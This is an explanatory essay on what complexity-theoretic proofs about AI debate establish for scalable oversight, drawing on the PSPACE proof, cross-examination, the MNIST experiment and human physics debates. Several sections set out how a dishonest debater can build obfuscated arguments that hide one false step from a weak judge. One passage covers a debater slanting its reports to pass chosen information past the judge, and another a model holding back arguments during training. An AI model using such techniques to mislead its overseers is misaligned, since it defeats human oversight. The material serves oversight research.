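# What complexity-theoretic proofs about AI debate establish about real oversight

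## What a debate guarantee says and what its terms mean

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method at OpenAI as a way to train the two systems, which play the game many times and learn from their wins and losses. Their central claim was that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Since then computer scientists, several of them at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), have proved theorems stating when an honest debater wins.

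The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. A standard example is training an AI to draft legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters. Developers must reward or reject each contract, but they cannot pay experts to read the whole of every one closely.

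Developers usually test a method of judging by comparing its verdicts with an answer key. Irving and colleagues could report that debate raised an image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% because somebody had already labelled the images. The long contract has no such label, and the people who might supply one are the people whose judgement is in doubt. Accuracy on the questions that matter most therefore can't be measured directly. A theorem appears to avoid this problem, since it covers answers that nobody has checked, including those that nobody could check. How much assurance it gives depends on what its terms mean.

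### The parts of a debate theorem

A debate theorem applies to a class of yes-or-no questions, which complexity theorists call a language, L. They write L(x) = 1 if the right answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. Considering only yes-or-no questions excludes little, because standard techniques can turn a search for a longer answer into a series of them.

Theorists sort these classes by the resources an answer takes, measured against the length n of the question. A resource is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon outruns any computer. Three classes come up throughout the work on debate:

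- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a single given number is prime.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses, is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true: finding the choice may be very hard, but checking one is easy.
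- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs, such as which player wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can solve only problems in P unaided.

The two debaters are usually called Alice and Bob. Alice claims an answer and Bob disputes it. They take part by sending messages, each of which may depend on the question and all earlier messages. The debate protocol fixes who speaks when and how the judge decides. The judge, called the verifier in formal papers, is an algorithm with little computing power. It reads the transcript, or a small part of it, and outputs a winner or a payoff, with one debater gaining whatever the other loses.

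Theorists bring non-mathematical questions, such as whether a contract clause protects the client, into the mathematics through a judgement oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, drop the studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics on what remains. This plan is represented by a computer program, M, which queries the oracle, O, each time it needs a judgement such as whether a study contains a clear flaw. The two together are written M^O.

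The oracle is a black box, which means that anyone can query it but nobody can inspect its workings. This restriction matters because the classical results in which one powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier need the full definition of the computation. They do not hold in general when the computation can query an arbitrary black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which aims to do without a second debater, explains that researchers added one because an opponent who points to the faulty step restores the result that is lost with a single prover.

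In the formal model, the debaters and the judge all consult the same oracle. In practice, the judge consults it by having a human rater answer a question, which takes human time, while an AI debater predicts the rater's answer from what it learned in training. The theorems assume that this prediction is exact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may credit the debaters with too much ability, and they leave open what happens if debaters can predict human judgement only approximately.

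The guarantee itself has two halves, completeness and soundness. The 2023 definition fixes an honest strategy for each debater and two numbers, c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if L(x) = 1, then against every possible Bob, honest Alice makes the judge accept with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if L(x) = 0, then against every possible Alice, honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts at or below s.

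A guarantee needs both completeness and soundness, because a judge who always accepts satisfies the first and one who always rejects satisfies the second. "Every possible" includes opponents with unlimited computing power, although the honest strategies must run in polynomial time. When the oracle's answers are fixed, the 2023 protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0. When human judgement is noisy, they reach c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this small gap. If each run is right with probability 3/5, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong about 2% of the time.

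Both halves of the guarantee also require one debater to play the honest strategy. If Alice lies and Bob plays badly, or the two collude, soundness does not apply.

### What counts as correct

In these theorems, L is defined so that the correct answer to x is whatever M^O returns on x. This is the answer someone would get by carrying out the entire computation without error, consulting the oracle at every step that called for it. For the caffeine question, it is the conclusion the plan would reach if human raters examined every study. For the contract, it is the verdict of experts who read every passage. Debate lets a judge reach the correct answer without doing all of that work.

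Debate cannot reach a better conclusion than the full computation that relies on the same human judgements. Suppose the raters regularly overlook one kind of statistical error. The full computation then keeps the flawed studies, and its conclusion inherits the mistake. A debater who argues for excluding them loses, because when the dispute narrows to a single study, the raters side with the opponent. Completeness and soundness still hold, but they guarantee only agreement with the full computation, which is wrong in this case. Similarly, an "honest" debater is formally one that is faithful to M^O, the computation with the raters' judgements as its oracle. Where the oracle errs, being faithful to it means departing from the facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible in many ways and list an oracle that errs on some of its questions as an open problem.

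The guarantee also covers only the verdict. A debater can often win with many different sets of acceptable statements, and it may choose among them for a purpose of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in a model based on the 2023 protocol, where a debater slants its reports by amounts too small to make it lose the debate. The judge still reaches the right verdict, but the slants also convey information the debater has chosen about a matter outside the question. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

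### Equilibria, and which questions the guarantee covers

The claim that honesty wins can mean different things in different theorems, depending partly on what the winner has to know about the opponent.

Suppose Alice gives Bob a report with three footnotes, one of which she may make false, and Bob has time to check only one. Alice scores 2 if a false footnote slips through, 1 for an honest report, and 0 if Bob catches her; Bob's score is the negative of hers. If Alice must commit to her choice first and Bob learns it before deciding what to check, he can catch any false footnote, so her best choice is an honest report. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays a best response to it. Bob's best response depends on which footnote Alice makes false, since checking the second would miss a lie in the third.

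If Bob has time to check all three footnotes, he catches any false one without needing to know anything about Alice's habits. The debate literature calls checking everything a dominant strategy here, because it secures the guaranteed result whatever the opponent does. The Stackelberg guarantee requires only that for every Alice there is some Bob who beats her lies, whereas the dominant-strategy guarantee requires a single Bob who beats the lies of every Alice.

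The 2023 definition of soundness is the stronger kind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves only the weaker kind, because its proof constructs Bob after fixing Alice's strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recovers the stronger kind for the same class of problems and argues that the stronger kind is much easier to train for. The paper reports no experiment on this, but the reasoning is plausible: Alice changes with every training update, so a Bob fitted to an earlier Alice may be useless against the current one.

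Theorems also differ in the questions they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for each question, while an average-case guarantee holds for questions drawn at random from a stated distribution and allows some wrong answers. The prover–estimator theorem is average-case. Under its conditions, Alice at equilibrium answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is an error level that the theorem's other conditions depend on. If ε is 0.01, she answers more than 95% correctly, which still allows nearly 50,000 wrong answers in a million. Those errors could all fall in one kind of question, and the guarantee doesn't apply to questions from a different distribution.

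A worst-case guarantee may still involve chance. The guarantee for the protocol of Li and colleagues covers every question, but a single debate catches a wrong answer only with some probability, so the overseer has to repeat the debate to be confident. Repetition reduces the chance of missing a wrong answer because that chance comes from the protocol's own random choices. It does not help with a question that an average-case theorem leaves among its exceptions.

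### A strategy that exists, a strategy that training finds, a strategy that a model uses

"Honesty wins in debate" can mean that a winning honest strategy exists, that training will find that strategy, or that a particular trained model is using it. The proofs address the first meaning, which people easily mistake for the third.

The notation makes this plain. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the guarantee for a question whose answer is yes as

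∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ : M(x, α, β) = 1.

Here M is the judge, the αs are the messages of the debater arguing for no, and the βs are the replies of the debater arguing for yes. Whatever the first debater says at each turn, the second has a reply that leads to the judge ruling for yes. The symbol ∃ means only that such a reply exists and doesn't specify how to find it. The debaters in that paper are all-powerful, so they can find it. Similarly, one player in turn-limited Go has an optimal strategy, but knowing this doesn't give us a program that plays it or show that a given program does.

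Some theorems also prove that every equilibrium of the game is honest, up to a small error. This is stronger than proving that one good strategy exists, but it still describes only debaters who are already at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues outline a safety argument with three separate claims: training has reached an approximate equilibrium, systems at such an equilibrium make few mistakes, and the error rate stays low after deployment. A debate theorem bears on the second claim. If a model holds back certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them, the first claim fails even though the theorem is still true.

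Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and treated whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting as an empirical question. Later theorems replaced much of the analogy with exact conditions, but an overseer applying one to a real system still has to make three assumptions.

One requirement is honest equilibria, which means that honesty must be the best available strategy in the real game, with its real judge and rewards, and the debaters must play at or close to that equilibrium. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is safe to assume, since it requires AI systems with the right incentives and at least one that tells the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that play near the equilibrium would also be honest, but admitted that they had no solid argument for this.

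The debaters must also be able to carry out the honest strategy. The 2018 theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. Later theorems require less, but in the 2023 model a debater must also be able to predict the judge's answers.

The remaining assumption is that judges do not err on small steps. A debate may narrow a dispute over a whole contract to one sentence, but somebody still has to rule on that sentence. In the basic model, the oracle's ruling is correct by definition, but a human rater's ruling can be wrong.

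## The 2018 proof that debate reaches PSPACE

The first theorem about AI debate is also the simplest to prove. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many messages, gives the right answer. The judge declares one of the two debaters, Alice or Bob, the winner. The proof first shows that under optimal play, the winner depends on whether a certain kind of logical formula is true. It then shows that every PSPACE question can be written as such a formula.

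### Alternating moves as a formula

If nobody debates, H must answer the question alone, so it can solve only problems in P. If Alice may send one message, x, before H rules, she can win if some x makes H(q, x) = 1. This gives the class NP, with Alice's message as the proof that H checks.

Now suppose Bob can reply. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday destination, with a judge who cannot survey every destination but can compare any two. Two messages are then enough to find the best destination. Alice names Alaska and Bob names Bali. If the judge prefers Bali, Bob wins, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she names a place that beats everything Bob could name. In symbols, she needs ∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that there is an answer x from Alice such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge rules for her.

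For a longer debate, we work backwards from the end. If one message remains and it is Alice's, she can win when at least one possible message makes H output 1. If the last message is Bob's, she wins only when H outputs 1 whatever he sends. We can label every such position as a win for Alice or for Bob, then step back one message and repeat, using the labels in place of H's rulings. When the labels reach the start of the debate, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

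∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ : H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

The outcome of optimal play therefore shows whether the formula is true. Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity*, teaches the same idea as a game in which players named ∃ and ∀ take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false. Consider a formula that is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. If ∃ moves first, ∀ makes the formula false by copying the move, but if ∀ moves first, ∃ makes it true by choosing the opposite value.

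Debate with a fixed number of messages reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Debate reaches PSPACE itself only if the number of messages grows with the length of the question.

### Halving a million-step computation

Irving and colleagues took the rest of the proof from a textbook. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the underlying result in *Alternation* (preliminary version 1976, full version 1981). They showed that polynomial-time machines that can alternate "there exists" and "for all" choices solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Their proof adapts Savitch's technique of repeatedly cutting a long computation in half.

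Suppose a program runs for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and its whole memory at any moment fits on one page. Alice claims that the page has particular contents when the program ends. The judge can check whether one page follows from another in a single step, but doesn't have time to check a million steps. Alice therefore states what the page contained at step 524,288, and Bob picks the half of the computation that he says is wrong. She then states what the page contained at the midpoint of that half, he picks again, and they keep going this way. The disputed stretch is 524,288 steps long after one round, 1,024 after ten and a single step after twenty, when the judge checks it.

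If Alice lied about the final state, Bob can always pick a half that starts in a true state and ends in a false one. It is the second half if her midpoint is correct and the first half if her midpoint is wrong. If he picks correctly every time, the judge ends up with a true state followed by a false one and can catch the lie by running one step of the program. If Alice was honest, all her midpoints are correct and the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob picks.

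The same game works for every problem in PSPACE. A program with s bits of memory has roughly 2ˢ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and then loop forever, so any program that halts does so within about 2ˢ steps. Repeatedly halving 2ˢ steps until one remains takes about s rounds, with messages about s bits long, so the transcript is about s² bits long, which is polynomial. Chandra and colleagues also proved the converse, that debate in this form can decide only problems in PSPACE. A computer can search all possible debates one branch at a time while storing only the current branch, so polynomial memory is enough to work out who wins.

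Irving and colleagues apply halving to counting as well. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. If Alice claims 82,026, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if those counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After twenty rounds, she is defending a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test that one number.

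Halving saves the judge time, but the debaters still need access to the whole computation. In the million-step example, Alice reveals only twenty midpoints, but Bob's choices determine which twenty, so she must be able to produce any of the 1,048,575 intermediate states. Bob needs them too, because he can't tell which half is false without knowing the true state at the midpoint. Alice could make a single step false and compute everything after it correctly from the false result, and if Bob guessed a half each time, his chance of reaching that step would be one in 1,048,576.

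For a million steps this hardly matters, since both debaters can run the program. For 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years. The judge can still settle the dispute in a hundred rounds, but only because the theorem assumes that the debaters already know every midpoint. A debater with ordinary computing power may be sure that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw behind it.

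The halving game also fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible on its own, and checking any single step would not reveal that the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed as part of the question, but they think practical systems probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic.

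### Cross-examination and NEXP

The halving game requires every state to fit into a message that the judge can read. This can fail for harder problems, such as those in the class NEXP. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, so the checking program's states may be too large for any transcript.

A team at OpenAI ran into an everyday version of this difficulty in 2019, when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters relied on terms that nobody could define fully in the space available. Suppose, counting primes again, that Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each list is correct under some reading of "between", but she has counted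 5 twice.

The team addressed this with cross-examination. Bob may question a separate copy of Alice, restored from an earlier point in the debate, that does not know what he will challenge. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, he attacks the claim of two primes, because 7 is then the only prime in the range. If it answers yes, he attacks the addition, because the ranges overlap. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, he shows the judge the two conflicting answers.

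The argument for NEXP applies this to states of exponential size. Bob can ask a copy of Alice for any single bit of any state or of the long proof. Since the copies don't know how the later debate goes, their answers act like an enormous table that Alice fixed at the start. Bob plays the halving game against this table, and the judge reads only the few bits involved in one step. If Alice's answer for one of those bits differs from the table, Bob asks fresh copies for the same bit until he can show a contradiction. Similarly, an older result on interactive proofs shows that a weak verifier can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two powerful provers who cannot communicate.

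Cross-examination adds further assumptions. The copies must have no way of learning what happened after the point from which they were restored, which is far easier to arrange for software than for people. Bob must also know how the copies will answer, or he can't tell which half of the table contains the error. The OpenAI team assumed he would, because both debaters are copies of one model and so know the same things. One commenter objected that each debater might rationally spend its effort on understanding its own side. A dishonest Alice also does best when Bob can't predict her but her own copies can, and the team suspected that the game has no equilibrium for this reason. If so, it is unclear what a guarantee about equilibrium play would apply to.

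### How the theorem relates to a real debate

Irving and colleagues called these arguments analogies. They did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, and superhuman ability may come from learning rather than from solving such problems. They concluded, more narrowly, that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can be trained to do. In theory, the only limits could be the models themselves and the developers' ability to train them.

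That conclusion depends heavily on optimal play. Suppose Alice has hidden a single false step, and Bob picks the right half 99% of the time. He must be right in every round to catch her, so he succeeds in about 82% of twenty-round debates and 37% of hundred-round debates. The theorem gives no bound for a debater who plays very well but not optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an essay that ranks training methods by the problems they could solve in principle, argues that debate reaches a smaller class if we drop the assumption of optimal play and count only problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify.

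The theorem also allows the designer to choose a different judge for each problem. For the million-step computation, that judge is a program that applies the rules of one step perfectly. A real overseer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues infer that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' ability limits debate, but their proof does not show whether human judges reach that level.

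### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until they had revealed four or six in total, and they could not misreport a pixel. The judge then ruled for whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher.

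In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before play began. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In another version, which was harder for the honest side, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie named in advance | Honest wins, lie not named |
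|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater had an advantage in every version, and much of it came from making the liar commit to a claim. Cross-examination relies on the same effect. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, where the liar easily persuaded the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater could often have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule did not allow it.

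The experiment relaxes the assumption of an exact judge, since its judge often made mistakes, and honesty still usually won. It nearly preserves the assumption of optimal play, because the debaters were search programs with full access to the judge that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Nobody trained them, so the results give no evidence on whether training would lead a model to play honestly. The debaters' advantage came from seeing more of the image than the judge, whereas the theorem concerns debaters who can compute more. Because no debater could state a false fact, the experiment did not test whether a judge can resolve a factual dispute.

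### Debates that stop too early

The theorem gives the debaters as many rounds as the formula needs. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied what happens when debaters get fewer. In their model, which the MNIST game inspired, the world is a list of features, and the right answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer, then reveals one feature per round for N rounds. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on every revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

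If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a ten-round debate is about a contract that is safe only if all eleven of its clauses are sound, and all eleven are. The honest debater shows that ten are sound while the opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge's confidence that the contract is safe is then the probability that the last clause is sound. If the judge thinks almost every clause in such contracts is defective, that confidence is close to zero, and the error is close to 1, the largest possible. The model's debaters foresee this, so their best opening answer is the one the judge will end up believing, even though both know it is false.

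For other questions the judge's error is only one half, but it occurs whatever the facts are. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the eleven clauses are sound, and each is as likely to be sound as not. Seeing ten of the clauses doesn't help the judge answer, so the judge's estimate stays at one half and is always off by one half. If the judge instead expects nearly all the clauses to be defective, each sound clause that a debater reveals switches the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. A dishonest debater can also use up time by raising an alarming problem that has a solution. The honest debater then has to spend one or more rounds explaining the solution before returning to the question.

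As a practical check, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order to see whether the result changes. If the last speaker has a large advantage, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can also be wrong without that advantage. In the odd-or-even example with evenly likely clauses, the judge wrongly ends at one half whoever speaks last.

Short debates do better under more favourable conditions. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their effects on the judge's log odds add up, and both sides can present their strongest arguments first. An overseer can then calculate the most that the remaining arguments could matter. If the trailing side's latest argument moved the log odds by 0.1 and five rounds remain, that side can gain at most 0.5 more, so the debate can safely stop if it trails by more than that. A different result covers questions in which each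 feature on the list can matter at most half as much as the one before it. When each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is an upper limit on how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 100 rounds, this is less than a thousandth of L.

Much of the trouble in this model comes from allowing debaters to reveal only raw facts. Kovařík and Carey expect richer claims to help. In the contract example, if the honest debater can claim that all eleven clauses are sound, the opponent has to name a defective one, and the judge needs to read only that clause. Halving also depends on such claims, but it can still fail if the debate stops early. After ten rounds, a million-step debate still has about 1,000 steps in dispute. If only one of them is false, a judge who has time to check one at random has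 about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters argue that a question would take too long to settle, and rewarding them if they defend this claim successfully. Overseers would notice if debaters made this argument so often that debate became useless. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater confidently answers a question that the debate is too short to settle, and the opponent cannot prove that it is too short.

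## Obfuscated arguments: when the honest debater cannot find the flaw

The PSPACE theorem assumes that an honest debater can find any flaw in an opponent's argument, however long the argument is. Experiments with human debaters showed that this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

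### Physics debates between people

The experiments were the OpenAI physics debates that led to cross-examination. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the early stages, from the second half of 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reported the main finding in December 2020. People who understood physics well played the part of the AI systems. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of judges who knew little physics. The questions came mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most readers. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

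The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The first judges were online workers, who often rushed. But the debates also failed with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Later the team accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

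Whenever the team found a way for the dishonest side to win, it changed the rules:

| What dishonest debaters could do | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round covers only one of them |
| Make true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
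| Switch between two meanings of a word | Debaters may cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Raise the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next claim |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is justified | Scores reward accurate probabilities |

These rules made the debates similar to the halving game, with English sentences in place of memory states. If a debater could not point to a flaw in an argument, the judge was to assume the argument was sound.

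Barnes ran into trouble with that assumption while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. She believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

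### A number that is hard to factor

The problem is easiest to see with prime numbers. Suppose the question is whether x is prime, and x is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that x is not prime without finding either factor. For example, if p is any prime above 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. This calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings, and it does not reveal the factors, 89 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, works on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of that size, and RSA encryption depends on this.

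Now let x have 617 digits, and suppose Alice claims it is prime. She and Bob can both run the test, so both know she is lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how she can defend the claim anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into, say, 1,024 intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor of x. If all these claims were true, x would be prime. The smaller of x's two prime factors lies in one of these intervals, so one claim is false and the other 1,023 are true.

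Bob must choose a claim to challenge. Alice then divides the interval it covers into 1,024 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After about a hundred rounds, the interval contains a single number, and the judge divides x by it. If Bob has chosen correctly every time, that number is a factor and Alice loses. If he has chosen wrongly even once, all her later claims are true and she wins.

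Alice can place the boundaries so that, as far as either debater knows, each interval is equally likely to contain the factor. If Bob guesses, his chance of choosing the right interval in all of the first three rounds is about one in a billion. He has no practical way to do much better, because any reliable method of choosing the right interval would factor x after a hundred uses.

The theorem still holds in this case. A debater with unlimited computing power would win by factoring x before the debate and choosing the right interval every time. Bob cannot carry out this strategy, so the theorem gives no assurance about a debate between real systems.

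Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. The proof could not show whether the problem would arise outside cryptography, because it assumes debaters who can find any flaw. People with ordinary abilities later found an everyday case while arguing about water pipes.

### Accepting or rejecting what nobody can refute

Bob has his own argument, consisting of the test result and a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that this proof contains an error she can't locate, which is the same complaint Bob makes about her argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this reply would succeed here, because Bob might convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of x. With longer arguments, the judge may have no such clue.

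Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest one looks the same but has one false step among its 1,000. A judge who has time to check only ten steps, chosen at random, will miss the false one 99% of the time. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, the judge will therefore accept the dishonest argument 99% of the time. But if the judge rejects any argument that might contain a hidden flaw, a dishonest opponent can defeat the honest argument just by insisting that it has a flaw somewhere.

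Whatever rule the judge follows, the judge accepts the honest argument at most one percentage point more often than the dishonest one, whereas completeness and soundness require a clear gap. Repeating the debate would produce a clear gap only after about as many checks as the argument has steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that an overseer who can make that many checks could skip the debate and check each argument in full.

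Declaring a draw doesn't help either. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that her team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in draws is useless.

Obfuscation also makes the payment rule penalize the honest debater. The rule was meant to penalize liars, and it assumes that an honest debater who pays to pursue a real flaw will recover the cost when the flaw is found. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater keeps paying without finding the flaw.

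### How easily such arguments arise

Barnes and Christiano show how to use formal logic to hide one false claim among any number of true ones. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that as far as anyone knows is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Bob, the honest debater, knows that exactly one of the claims is wrong, but he can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

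Alice defends each of these claims in a similar way. To support a claim P, she picks a new uncertain statement, B, and makes two claims. The first is that B implies P. The second is that if B implies P, then P is true. Both claims are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Each level doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten levels Bob faces 1,024 claims and does not know which one to attack.

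In ordinary language, the liar chooses a subclaim that an honest debater might make. The subclaim has about an even chance of being true even if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar defends it and repeats the process. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in their examples except to look over every claim.

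Researchers also looked for features that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can ruin them, but the same was true of the honest arguments. Two honest arguments about the physics puzzles had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. On the smallest claims in these arguments, the two sides' stated probabilities differed by no more than about four percentage points. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side.

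The evidence that dishonest debaters can do this reliably is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some such arguments, looked them over and become pessimistic. A reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, and infer that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. "Emerged naturally" describes the pipe debate better than the arguments the team set out to construct. The experiments make a good case that obfuscated arguments are possible on everyday subjects, but do not establish how common such arguments would be.

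Debates between language models have added little evidence about obfuscated arguments, partly because of the tasks researchers chose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that initial experiments focused on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters see the passage, but the judge sees only short quotations from it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise hid a story from the judge. In such tasks, an honest debater can often refute a lie by quoting the right sentence, which leaves little room for obfuscation.

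Guan and Hou (2026) state in *When Debate Fails* that earlier debates between language models did not address the problem of obfuscated arguments. They trained small models on a protocol designed to counter it, but they also used QuALITY and attribute the failures they found to the training process. A direct test would need questions like the physics puzzles, where a debater can be confident of the answer but unable to find the error in an argument against it.

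### What the problem means for debate and related methods

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes for debate had been too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, an overseer can trust only conclusions in MA, not everything in PSPACE or NEXP. MA is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. The debaters must then be able to write out the whole argument, which may be too long for an unaided person to follow but can't be exponentially long.

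Experts can't write out much of what they know as an argument. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. For example, a physicist may have learned from many problems that reasoning about energy is more reliable than adding up forces. In theory, a debater could defend this rule of thumb by stating how well it worked on each half of the past examples, and the opponent could challenge either half. In practice, training leaves a model with the rule but no record of the examples, so neither debater could do this well.

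The problem also affects iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train a model to imitate a person who splits a question into parts and passes them to copies of the model. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. As a comment on the 2020 report explains, an overseer can't always tell whether the split was good without working through all the parts. The difficulty arises from trusting a large argument after checking only a small part of it. Iterated amplification has no dishonest opponent, so better rules for debate would not remove the difficulty.

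An overseer can still trust an argument that is short enough to check in full, or one whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument can reach a false conclusion only when at least 200 of its steps are false, then checking 20 steps at random will catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument, so they began to look for ways to check the general rules that a model learns from data, instead of arguing over each conclusion.

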